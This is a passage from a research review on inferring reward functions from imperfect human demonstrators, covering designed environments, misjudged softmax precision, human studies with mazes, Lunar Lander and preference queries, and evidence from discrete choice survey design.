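Kleine Buening and colleagues expect their method to avoid the problem. They argue that the environments it picks are "in general solvable for the expert", because regret is close to zero where every policy earns the same. Their continuous maze experiment supports this, as one of the 20 environments disabled the demonstrator completely and the method avoided it in all five runs. But the learner calculates regret from its beliefs rather than the true reward. Until it has ruled out goals inside a sealed area, its hypotheses disagree about where to go there,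 so regret can be well above zero. The protection is therefore weakest in the first rounds.

They also write that a maze with no solution yields no information, which contradicts what Villin and colleagues found. Both used softmax demonstrators, whose wandering in such a maze does reveal that the reachable squares are alike. Under the regret criterion, that knowledge matters only if it would change what the learner does in some environment. For human demonstrators, the regret criterion seems safer, because it favours mazes where the person has something to gain.

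### Errors of a known kind

Giving up is a systematic error, and Chan and colleagues studied how such errors affect the inference. They modeled eight kinds of imperfect planning by changing the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, one simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, and another overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The softmax model is one of the eight. They ran exact Bayesian inference on 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards.

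When the learner knew both the kind and the degree of error, it often inferred the reward better from imperfect demonstrators than from a perfect one. Given enough data, this was true of seven of the eight kinds of error in at least one setting. The exception was a model of loss aversion.

Their short-horizon example shows why. On a grid of 25 squares with holes to avoid, one reward is worth 4 and another, nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. Someone who plans to the end heads for the 4 either way, so her route doesn't reveal the smaller reward's value. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so a learner that knows about the short horizon can tell the two cases apart. Like the wall in the three-goal maze, the short horizon removes the dominant option from the comparison.

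Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a driving simulation, in which a car has to merge between two slower cars. The driver's weight on keeping up speed had four possible values, so a learner that initially considers them equally likely has two bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if the weight was high enough, and the learner gained about one bit. A second inference method also did better with shorter planning horizons, but this is weaker evidence because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights.

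The advantage disappears if the learner doesn't know about the error. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume a softmax demonstrator with a precision of 10 in every case, the harm to its inferences was much larger than any difference between the kinds of error. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. On the grid, a person who looks four steps ahead may walk to the smaller reward because the larger one is beyond her horizon. A softmax learner concludes that the smaller reward can't be worth much less than the larger one. As in the example of the shopper and the peanuts, the learner treats an option the person never considered as one she rejected.

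The learner's model doesn't have to be exact, however. In many cases, getting the kind of error right was enough, even if its degree was wrong. A learner that treated short-sightedness as heavy discounting, when the person was really planning a fixed number of steps ahead, still did better than one that assumed a softmax. So did a learner that made the opposite mistake. Even rough knowledge of the driver's errors abroad also helped. If an unfamiliar maze mainly shortens people's planning, a designer would gain a lot from knowing that, even without knowing by how many steps.

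### Assuming too much or too little precision

Often the designer won't know the kind of error and can adjust only the softmax precision, β. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong β. They simulated demonstrators on a grid with four values of β, which produced behaviour from random to optimal, and had the learner assume each value in turn for every demonstrator. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

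With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower precision than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had reached a compatible result with short-sighted demonstrators, where raising the assumed precision worsened the inferred reward and lowering it helped.

A learner that assumes a low precision attributes more of the person's behavior to chance. Suppose the left-hand corridor of the three-goal maze is closed, B is a goal, and the person's first step is straight ahead by mistake. If the learner assumes a precision of 50, it treats this step as evidence of 38 to 1 that B is not a goal. If it assumes a precision of 25, the odds are only about 6 to 1, and the person's next few steps can easily reverse them.

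However, the advice applies to finding the best action, not to measuring the strength of a preference. Suppose the driver abroad has a precision of 0.6, no lean, and a weight of 0.5 on quiet. A learner that assumes a precision of 0.8 will estimate the weight at 0.375, and one that assumes 0.4 will estimate it at 0.75. The underestimate of precision causes twice the error of the overestimate because it inflates the weight. This error matters once the learner combines the weight with weights from another environment.

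### The missing simulation

None of these simulations includes practice. In the grid mazes of Kleine Buening and colleagues and in all the environments of Villin and colleagues, the demonstrator calculates its policy for the exact layout and acts with the same precision however strange the layout is. In the continuous tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a separate demonstrator for each environment, with identical settings and for the same number of steps, so every environment was equally familiar. Bajgar and colleagues also tested expected information gain with synthetic grids and demonstrations, and called the work a stepping stone towards more realistic settings.

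The methods do allow for some error in the precision. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the learner can infer the precision along with the reward, and the guarantee of Villin and colleagues covers the case where the precision is wrong. In both cases, though, a single value has to fit every environment. Work on learning rewards from people's judgements comes closest to letting the precision vary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Daniels-Koch and Freedman let it depend on the question and the person answering, and that estimating it requires a calibration reward because the judgements alone don't determine it.

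A simulation of unfamiliarity could reuse the 100 mazes of Villin and colleagues. One maze would be the practised one, and the distance d of any other maze would be the number of squares on which some move now leads somewhere else. The demonstrator's precision would fall with distance, for example as

β(d) = 20 · 2^(−d/k)

so that it halves with every k changed squares, while the learner would go on assuming 20 everywhere. The researchers would compare the information rule, the regret rule, cycling, and a rule restricted to small changes to the practised maze, and make k smaller until the designed mazes no longer won. They would have to repeat this for different numbers of runs, because the best rule may change as runs accumulate, as the best environment did for the driver.

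The effect could be large. In the three-goal maze with the left-hand corridor closed, a demonstrator with a precision of 50 takes a wrong first step 2.5 per cent of the time if B is a goal and 6 per cent if it isn't. If the new wall halves her precision, those figures rise to 14 and 21 per cent.

The same simulation could model practice by letting the precision recover with each run in a maze, so that spreading the runs over many mazes would lower the average precision. Villin and colleagues used one run per round, but their theorem's guarantee is no worse with many runs per round, so a designer could give people time to learn each maze.

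A simulation that only lowers the demonstrator's precision would overstate how well the information rule performs. In a sealed maze, a softmax demonstrator has nothing to choose between, so it moves at random whatever its precision, and the maze stays as informative as before. The simulation would also need demonstrators who plan with the old map until they walk into a new wall, and who search a sealed maze for an exit and then stop.

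## Human demonstrators in designed environments

People's true rewards are unknown, but an experimenter can tell participants what to aim for and check whether the learner recovers it. *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design* (Sobti, Shome and Kavraki, 2023) used this approach in the most direct test of designed environments with people. Twenty university students who knew little about robotics each received a written rule, and together they gave 600 demonstrations of following it.

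### Rules about the order of visits

Participants used the keyboard to move a simulated robot around a flat screen. They had to visit four coloured diamonds and avoid two maroon rectangles. Each group of five people had a different rule about the order of the visits, and the learner had to work out the rule from that group's runs. A rule only sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas a reward gives each run a number, but the identification problem is the same because many rules fit the same run.

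When a run satisfies two rules, the learner doubles the odds in favour of the stricter one for each extra constraint it has. Suppose a participant may visit the diamonds in any order but sees the same layout ten times. She will probably take the same short route every time. If a complete order counts as three constraints, each run multiplies the odds of that order over "any order" by 8, and ten runs multiply them by about a billion.

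The learner therefore needs runs in different orders, which people have no reason to supply in an unchanging layout. Sobti and colleagues give them a reason. Their program lists the orderings that the runs so far support most and reverses as many of them as it can without contradiction, sometimes stopping early at random. It then builds a layout in which the resulting order is the shortest route:

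1. The program places the rectangles, a starting point and the last diamond in the order at random.
2. A path planner finds the shortest route from the start to that diamond that avoids the rectangles.
3. The program puts the other diamonds along this route in the chosen order and adds a little noise to the positions.

A participant who wants a short route will now visit the diamonds in an order that the learner has probably not seen, unless the rule forbids that order. Because the program works backwards from a route, it also doesn't have to search about 53 billion arrangements of six objects on a coarse grid. In one sequence, the first run suggested that blue comes after red, so the next layout put green, blue and red along the shortest route in that order. The participant still went to red before blue, which supported the learner's belief.

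Every participant gave ten runs in a fixed layout, ten in random layouts and ten in designed ones, with the order of the three sets randomised. The error was the mismatch between the runs that the inferred rule allows and those that the true rule allows. The results depended on how much freedom the rule left:

- **Red, blue, green, yellow, in that order.** Only one order is possible, and all three kinds of layout worked well.
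- **Any order.** All 24 orders are possible. In the fixed layout people gave very similar runs, and the learner inferred an order that the rule did not require. Random layouts did much better, and designed layouts did better still.
- **Blue before green.** This leaves 12 orders. The learner never converged on the rule in the fixed layout and made slow progress with random ones, but it reached a low error within ten designed layouts.
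- **Blue before both green and yellow.** This leaves 8 orders, and the designed layouts again had the advantage.

### Why the participants' mistakes did little harm

Some participants broke their rule. Sobti and colleagues report that this made the estimates fluctuate, but that the designed layouts still led to more accurate rules than the other two kinds of layout.

The learner can tolerate only a few such mistakes, because it gives a run that breaks a rule a small fixed probability under that rule. If the rule is blue before green and the probability is 0.01, each correct run favours the rule over "any order" by 2 to 1, while a run with green first counts 100 to 1 against it. After ten runs with one mistake, the evidence still favours the true rule by about 5 to 1. With two mistakes, it favours "any order" by about 40 to 1. Rule-breaking was therefore probably rare, unless the actual probability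 was set much higher.

Inefficient routes matter less because the planner is used only to choose the layout, and the learner updates its beliefs from the order of the visits, regardless of which route was shortest. A participant who wanders or overlooks a short cut may give a less informative run, but the learner doesn't infer a preference from the detour. In the maze with the unnoticed opening, by contrast, the learner took a detour as evidence of lava. The simpler inference also discards some evidence. A participant who gives up a shorter route to reach red before blue reveals more about their preferences than one who happened to start near red, yet both runs count the same. Nor does it protect against habits, because someone who always starts with red will mislead the learner much as the fixed layout did.

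The task was also forgiving. Participants had the rule in writing and could see the whole screen, and the robot moved the same way in every layout. A new layout changed the positions of six familiar objects but gave participants nothing new to learn about how the game responded.

Even so, designed layouts probably cause more rule-breaking than random ones. A diamond counts as visited as soon as the robot touches it. If blue must come before green and the layout puts green on the shortest route to blue, the participant has to steer around green. The program will tend to build such layouts because earlier runs support the order that the rule requires.

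Sobti and colleagues do not give error rates by layout, but their public dataset should allow the comparison. They say it contains the sequence of visits in each run, the true rule and the time the participant took, so anyone could count the broken rules among the 200 runs in each kind of layout. Comparing fixed with random layouts would show the effect of novelty, since people repeated the fixed layout ten times, and comparing random with designed layouts would show the effect of putting the wrong order on the shortest route. Small effects would be hard to detect, since a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would be about two standard errors even if all the runs were independent. The listed data omit the robot's path, so detours would show up only as longer times. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses similar measures, failed attempts and teaching time, for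 26 people who taught with guidance from a learning algorithm.

### Playing with the wrong physics

Many environments are unfamiliar because actions have unexpected effects. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied such a case in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, using Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags.

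Twelve people played a landing game for 9 to 18 practice rounds and then 45 rounds without help. The researchers knew where each player was trying to land, so they could look for the physics that would have made the player's key presses close to optimal. They compared 100 versions of the game with different engine power, speed and other settings. Speed mattered most, and the version that best explained the key presses ran more slowly than the real game. Forces are weaker in a slower game, so the players acted as though they underestimated gravity.

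The error was systematic, and the participants shared it. Reddy and colleagues fitted the physics to the play of earlier participants and checked that each new participant's own rounds gave the same result. Practice did not remove the error quickly. Participants rated "I improved over time" 3.08 on average for their unaided rounds, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for demonstrators who are still learning needs a long record, and fifty or sixty rounds of this game were evidently not enough. The study had no group of experienced players, so it does not show how much of the error came from unfamiliarity.

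Reddy and colleagues then used the fitted physics to help the same people play. When a player pressed a key, a program worked out where the player expected the lander to go in the slower game and fired the engine that would take it there in the real one. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the program also cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which probably makes the game easier whatever the player believes, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that the fitted beliefs were right.

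Reddy and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people know the real physics but use a simpler version because the real one is too demanding to plan with. A learner can work with either explanation as long as it predicts the key presses. A designer needs to know which is correct, because briefly explaining the physics could correct a false belief but would not make planning easier.

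The benefit for reward inference itself appeared only with simulated people. On a grid of 49 squares, a simulated person mixed up the four movement keys, for example taking "left" for "down", but otherwise acted almost optimally. A learner that assumed the person knew the keys inferred the wrong reward. A learner that first learned the mix-up from tasks with known goals inferred an accurate one. One such task is too few, because the learner could explain any key press by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. Estimating the mix-up and the reward together from the same runs was better than guessing but much worse than learning the mix-up first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a person's wants cannot be separated from their errors using behaviour alone.

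### A better human model and a better reward

Four years later, Hong and colleagues used the same game to test whether improving the human model improves the inferred reward. The unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, including members of the researchers' own laboratory at Berkeley, and a program trained to imitate their pooled rounds stood in for them in the calculations. The players failed to allow properly for gravity, as Reddy and colleagues had found, and crashed before moving far enough sideways, mostly when the pad was away from the middle of the screen.

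The learner modeled the human as copying the imitation program with probability α and otherwise acting like a near-optimal pilot. As α rose, the model moved closer to the human data, and the error in the inferred pad position fell. A small error in the model never produced a very large error in the inferred reward. The pattern was the same when Hong and colleagues kept the learner's model near-optimal and varied the demonstrator between the near-optimal pilot and the imitation program.

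The experiment is a favourable case. At α = 1 the model and the demonstrator are the same program, so the reward error has to be small. The test covers only one direct path to that point, and a researcher improving a model of real people has no such path. Pooling also averages out the individual quirks behind the worst case that Hong and colleagues proved, and the players had only a few discrete actions, which that proof doesn't cover. The three versions of the game differed in the pad's location, which is the reward, so the results are weak evidence of how errors change with the environment.

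Hong and colleagues varied practice, but with a simulated player. They stopped the player's training at different points, while the learner assumed the player was fully trained. The error in the inferred reward rose with the error in the human model, but less than proportionally. A designer might therefore expect moderate harm from a half-trained demonstrator, at least when the environment stays the same throughout training.

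### Questions that are informative and easy

A learner can show people two finished trajectories and ask which they prefer, which requires judgement but no skill with the controls. But people may do badly on the most informative questions, just as they may in the most informative environments.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose the question expected to rule out the most reward hypotheses. It would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could answer it reliably.

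The fault lies in the score. For two options, volume removal gives a question the score

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the first answer, averaged over all the reward hypotheses. The score is highest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. One way to get p = 1/2 is for half the hypotheses to predict the first answer with confidence and the other half the second. Another is for every hypothesis to predict a coin toss. Two identical trajectories therefore get the top score. Expected information gain gives one bit to the question that divides the hypotheses and nothing to the coin toss.

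Bıyık and colleagues tried both methods on 100 simulated people in four robot tasks. Information gain led to faster learning of the reward and fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further.

The researchers then tested the methods on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier. In the simulated tasks, they also said less often that they could not tell the two trajectories in these questions apart. At the end of the simulated tasks, they watched one trajectory planned with each learned reward and on average preferred the one from information gain. Unlike in the tests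 with simulated people, the researchers could not count wrong answers, because the participants were expressing their own preferences.

These results are evidence against the idea that informative questions must be hard. But when questions are scored by information gain, an easy question is one whose options differ a lot in value under the learner's model. The score does not change if a trajectory is confusing to watch or the scene is strange. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the accuracy of the human model and suggest fitting the model to each user. They also let the designer subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for instance to favour questions in which one feature differs more than the rest. The learner should then stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty, because more answers can only reduce what a further question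 is expected to reveal.

### Designed scenes for comparison questions

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds environment design to these questions, an idea it takes from Kleine Buening and colleagues. The program samples several reward hypotheses from its current beliefs, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information gain. It repeats this in many imagined scenes and shows the person the best pair it finds. In one task, a robot carries coffee over a cluttered table, and the program moves the objects. In the other, a delivery robot crosses a street network, and the program changes the road surfaces.

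Twenty-five people answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, which provided a true reward to compare with the inferred ones. One rival method used random trajectories in randomised scenes. The other used a single scene and generated trajectories from its current best estimate of the reward, with some random variation. The table gives the medians. A correlation of 1 means the inferred reward matches the true one up to its scale and zero point.

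| | Designed scenes | Randomised scenes | Fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The designed scenes gave the most accurate rewards and the easiest questions. Their advantages over the rival methods were all statistically significant, except for accuracy compared with randomised scenes in the coffee task. A likely reason the questions were easier is that each trajectory is the best one for some possible reward, so it looks purposeful. The study cannot separate this effect from that of the scenes, because both rival methods also used other kinds of trajectory.

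The delivery task also shows how simulated people can mislead a designer. In simulation, random trajectories in randomised scenes had done about as well as designed scenes. The random trajectories were more varied because they did not have to reach the destination. A simulated user knows the exact length and surfaces of any route, but a real person has to judge them from two wandering arrows on a map. The two experiments are not fully comparable, since the simulation continued for more than six questions. Tung and colleagues do not report how many answers went against the instructions, which would have measured human error directly.

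*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps the scene fixed and makes the questions more informative in another way. A robot learns to carry a cup of coffee from demonstrations in which the person has neglected a feature, such as the distance to the laptop. Ordinary preference learning starts from what the demonstrations seem to show, so it uses its early questions to correct false conclusions about the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues first make the learner completely uncertain about neglected features, while keeping its beliefs about the features that the person taught well and setting the weights of irrelevant objects close to zero. The questions with the highest information gain then concern the neglected features. With simulated people, this raised the robot's reward by 13 per cent after five questions, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected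 features.

In a study with 12 people who answered ten questions per task, it significantly improved the learned reward and had almost no effect on reported workload. Telling people which feature to attend to helped further. Answering questions was also less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, with an average rating of 3.8, compared with 31.7 from 12 other people who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study by Merker and colleagues. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

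In the new study, the experimenters told the learner which feature had been neglected, which gave participants an advantage that a real user would lack. In the simulations, the robot had to work this out from the demonstrations. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started with a worse reward, though the answers eventually made up for the loss.

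## Evidence from choice surveys and human labelling

Participants in the robot studies each answered a few dozen questions. Market researchers, transport planners and health economists have run larger studies of the same kind for decades, and some of these studies deliberately varied how informative the questions were. In a discrete choice experiment, a respondent sees several options described by the same attributes and picks one. For example, Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, analysed a survey about pizza whose attributes included price ($12 to $18) and delivery time (10 to 40 minutes). The researchers decide which pizzas to offer together, and infer from the answers how much weight people give to each attribute.

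The usual model of a choice survey is a softmax demonstrator making a single choice, with a weight on each attribute in place of a reward function. Survey researchers usually refer to error variance, which is proportional to 1/β², instead of the precision β. If the error variance doubles, precision falls by 29 per cent, and a person who used to pick the better of two options 80 per cent of the time will pick it 73 per cent of the time.

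### What makes a survey design efficient

A survey design is statistically efficient if the expected standard errors of the weights are small for a given number of answers. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the calculation. The researcher assumes values for the weights, works out the probability of each choice, and uses these to calculate the Fisher information matrix, whose inverse gives the variances of the estimates. The researcher then changes the attribute levels to make the variances as small as possible.

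Researchers have to assume values for the weights before anyone has answered. Some use fixed values, often zero, and others average over a range of plausible values. Still others update their assumptions as the answers come in, which the learner of Villin and colleagues also does with its mazes.

To compare two designs, Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, use the ratio

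(det C₁ / det C₂)^(1/m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the information matrices of the designs and m is the number of weights. Doubling the number of respondents doubles every entry of a matrix, so a ratio of 2 means that the first design needs half as many people as the second.

Suppose a customer would pay up to $6 to get a pizza half an hour sooner, and a $6 difference is worth 1.2 units to her at a precision of 1. If the survey offers a $12 pizza in 10 minutes against an $18 pizza in 40 minutes, the first is better on both counts and she picks it 92 per cent of the time. If it offers a $12 pizza in 40 minutes against an $18 pizza in 10 minutes, she is equally likely to pick either. The factor p · (1 − p) is 0.076 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the second is more than three times as informative under the model, but it also takes her more thought to answer.

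### Less consistent answers to more efficient questions

Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested whether statistically efficient designs demand more mental effort. They ran 44 experiments in two product categories, varying the number of attributes and the differences between attribute levels. Respondents answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose. This relationship held regardless of the number of attributes and remained statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences in people's preferences. Ribeiro and colleagues, who include Louviere, describe the finding as a rise in error variance that did not depend on which criterion the designers had used.

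This is the same conflict that a designer of environments faces, measured on real people. Whether it matters depends on the size of the effect. For a near-even choice, the information about the weights is proportional to β², and so inversely proportional to the error variance. A design that is twice as efficient as another therefore remains more informative until it doubles the error variance. In the pizza example, the harder question loses its advantage if the customer's precision falls to 55 per cent of what it was on the easy one. A loss of consistency can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than that.

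Other studies suggest that efficient designs can still give more precise estimates, even if people answer them less consistently. Ribeiro and colleagues report that Bliemer and Rose (2011) compared efficient with traditional designs in a survey of air travellers and obtained lower standard errors from the efficient ones. Those standard errors came from real answers, so they already reflect any extra inconsistency caused by the efficient designs. Bliemer and Rose suspected that there was some inconsistency of this kind, because traditional designs contain more questions in which one option is better in every way, like the first pizza question. Viney, Savage and Louviere (2005) found more random variation in answers when the options were deliberately balanced in value, but the design did not change the underlying weights.

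The distinction between random variation and changed weights affects what a researcher does next. Lower precision shrinks all the estimated weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The customer who would pay $6 for the quicker pizza is still indifferent at $6 when she is tired or confused, but her choices at $5 and $7 become less predictable. Economists mostly want these ratios, which they call willingness to pay, so they can accept some loss of precision if they recruit more people. They would have the driver's problem, with one weight measured at home and another abroad, if they estimated the weight on price from an easy survey and the weight on time from a hard one.

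### Simple rules and ignored attributes

Recruiting more people doesn't remove every effect of a design. Olsen and Meyerhoff (2017), in *Will the alphabet soup of design criteria affect discrete choice experiment results?*, compared four designs for a survey about ground beef. All four performed rather well by the usual statistical standards, but their estimates of willingness to pay differed significantly in several cases, even with many observations. Less precise choices alone would not produce these differences, because willingness to pay is a ratio of coefficients and the precision of choices cancels out.

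One likely reason is that people stop weighing every attribute. In the companion study by Louviere, Street and colleagues, twelve students each ranked the flights in 16 sets of four. The flights had six attributes, and the results indicated that each student considered two or three of them. The design made this easy because every set contained all four fares, so a student could always rank the flights by fare alone. A model fitted to such answers fits them perfectly and gives every other attribute a weight of exactly zero. The student may well care about the number of stops, but no question in that survey would reveal it.

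If two flights have the same fare, the student has to compare them on something else. Survey designers call a shared value like this attribute level overlap. It works like the wall across the left-hand corridor of the maze, which led the person to reveal a preference that the nearest goal had hidden. Overlap also makes the survey less efficient, because the answer to a question gives no information about an attribute that is the same in both options.

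Overlap can make people's choices consistent enough to offset the information it loses. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, found that overlap raised the consistency of people's choices by 30 per cent and cut the number who abandoned the survey by 30 per cent. Adding colour coding raised the total gain in consistency to more than 60 per cent. If consistency here means precision, and each question holds two of five attributes equal, each attribute varies in three-fifths of the questions. Overlap alone then multiplies the information by about 0.6 × 1.3², or 1.01, which is roughly break-even. With colour coding the factor is about 1.5, though colour coding without overlap might provide some of that gain.

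This calculation leaves out the most useful effect, which is that people attended to more of the attributes. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, by the same researchers, reports that people attended to an average of only two of five attributes in the plain version of a survey, and 14 per cent dropped out. Overlap or colour coding alone raised the average to three attributes, and both together raised it to four, with 8 per cent dropping out. The drop-out rates fit the percentages in the 2018 paper, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. A precision parameter can't represent the change from two attributes to four. A learner that assumed softmax choice based on all five attributes would have inferred from the plain survey that people didn't care about the attributes they ignored.

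Ribeiro and colleagues looked for simple rules by asking whether some set of weights could explain every answer a person gave, without error. A person who follows a simple rule will pass this test, but so will many others. With four products and four questions about pairs of them, there are 16 possible sets of answers, and 8 of them fit some set of weights, so someone answering by coin toss would pass half the time. With all six pairs, the chance falls to one in eight. To account for these chance passes, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 1,000 random respondents for each design.

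The researchers applied the test to surveys on carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza, with 32 or 33 designs in each and about 50 people per design. Perfectly explainable answers were more common when the options in a question differed in more attributes. In the carbon and solar surveys, an increase of two standard deviations in that difference multiplied the odds of such answers by 16 to 18, even after the researchers allowed for random answers. The effect was smaller in the flight and pizza surveys and not statistically significant. The type of design mattered less, and most differences between types were no longer significant once the analysis included the random baseline, though one type still produced clearly fewer perfectly explainable answers about pizza.

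The evidence does not fully support Ribeiro and colleagues' conclusion that some designs induce simple decision rules. Options that differ in more attributes tend to differ more in value, so a person with constant precision would make fewer mistakes even without using a simple rule. A baseline of random answers cannot account for this, because random respondents have no preferences. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the 44 experiments, where answers became less consistent as efficiency rose. Both could be true if people adopt different simple rules, since each person would then be predictable while the group looked noisy, but neither study tests this.

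An efficient design can give biased estimates, even when people make no unusual errors, if it leaves out questions needed to identify their true preferences. Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009), in *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, simulated respondents whose liking for one attribute depended on the others. Their survey used only four of the eight possible combinations of three attributes, a common choice when a researcher expects the attributes' effects to add up. The true weights were −1, 0.5 and 0.5, but the estimates averaged −0.77, 0.15 and 0.14. In those four combinations, each attribute always takes the opposite value to the product of the other two, so the answers identify only the difference between its weight and that of their interaction. Using all eight combinations removed the bias.

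### How precision changes over a series of questions

Choice surveys also provide a way to measure practice. If precision can change from one question to the next, the researcher can make it depend on the question's position t:

β(t) = exp(δ₀ + δ₁ · t)

The exponential keeps precision positive, and δ₁ is estimated from the data, with a positive value indicating learning and a negative value indicating fatigue. If δ₁ were −0.02, precision would fall by 26 per cent over 15 questions. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* uses such a model for Dutch valuations of health states. The questions have to be comparable, or a hard question late in the survey will look like fatigue. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* deals with this by dividing eight tasks into two identical sequences of four and checking whether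 people answer the second less consistently.

The results are mixed, and most of the effects are small:

- In a health survey with three batches of five questions, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that the error variance grew towards the end, which its researchers read as fatigue.
- *Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses' shift preferences, found a statistically clear effect of position over 12 questions, but including it improved the model's fit by only about a tenth of one per cent.
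- *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that error variance and drop-out increase as a survey approaches 20 questions. It adds that the first few answers may be noisier as well, so practice questions may help.
- Hess, Hensher and Daly tested five data sets for a change in precision while controlling for people's familiarity with the market, and found no fatigue, according to *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish survey about beef that relied on this result to ask 22 questions.

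Ribeiro and colleagues cite similar disagreements. One study varied several features of a survey at once and found that the number of questions had the least influence on error variance. Another found that the number of questions had no significant effect on willingness to pay in Australia, a limited effect in Taiwan and a fairly large one in Chile.

The nurses' dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger over the 12 questions, while their views on night work and pay hardly changed. A change in precision alone would have moved all three together. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses were becoming clearer about what they wanted, getting tired or answering strategically. The explanation matters for a learner trying to infer a reward, because the late answers are the better guide if practice clarifies preferences, but the early answers are better if people tire.

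Experimental economists use the same parameter for players in games, where the payoff is money and its size is known. In quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by a softmax rule and expects the others to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the model in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* and reasoned that precision should rise with experience, because players learn what each action pays. An increase over the rounds of a game isn't direct evidence about practice in a maze, because the payoff of an action in a game depends on the opponents. A player may be learning how the others behave without getting better at choosing.

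Respondents to choice surveys mostly need practice with the questionnaire, since they have bought pizzas and taken flights before. Jonker and colleagues found that overlap was enough to avoid learning effects in the first questions. Lunar Lander players were much less familiar with their task, and still misjudged the physics after dozens of rounds. The small effects of question position in surveys are therefore poor evidence that designers of environments can neglect practice.

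### Images that nobody can classify

A training example that the learner makes up is machine learning's closest parallel to a maze that nobody has walked. In *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, Baum and Lang (1992) let a learner construct images of handwritten characters and asked people to classify them. Many of the images contained no recognisable character, only an artificial blend of several. The learner needed examples close to the boundary between two classes, but people could not meaningfully classify images there.

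A learner that searches by halving soon reaches images that people can't label reliably. Suppose it blends a 3 gradually into an 8 on a scale from 0 to 1. People see a 3 below 0.35 and an 8 above 0.45, and they guess in between. The learner queries 0.5 and gets the label "8", then queries 0.25 and gets "3". Its third query, 0.375, is already in the range where people guess, and so are most of the later ones. An image drawn at random from the scale would be in that range only one time in ten. Amin and Singh's gambles would have the same problem.

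Later researchers mostly had the learner select real examples from a pool instead of inventing them. This removes the nonsense images, but a selected example can still be ambiguous. If the learner picks the cases it is least sure about, the labeller will also find some of them doubtful, while others will be hard only for the learner. Asking the same person twice helps to tell the two kinds apart, since a labeller who is guessing will contradict herself about half the time. Asking two different people does not help, because they may disagree even when both are sure. For example, if half the people in a survey always want the cheapest flight and the other half always want the fastest, the answers to some questions will be split evenly although nobody is in doubt.

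*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* measured the difficulty of each choice by how similar the options were in value to that person. Participants took longer over difficult choices and were more inconsistent on them, but difficulty accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variation in inconsistency. Difficulty can matter even when it explains so little of the variation. If people went wrong on 10 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of equally many hard ones, difficulty would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether a given answer was wrong, because chance decides most of it. Still, the low figure suggests that most inconsistency has other sources and that a designer who only avoids near-ties will not get rid of it.

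### From a questionnaire to a maze

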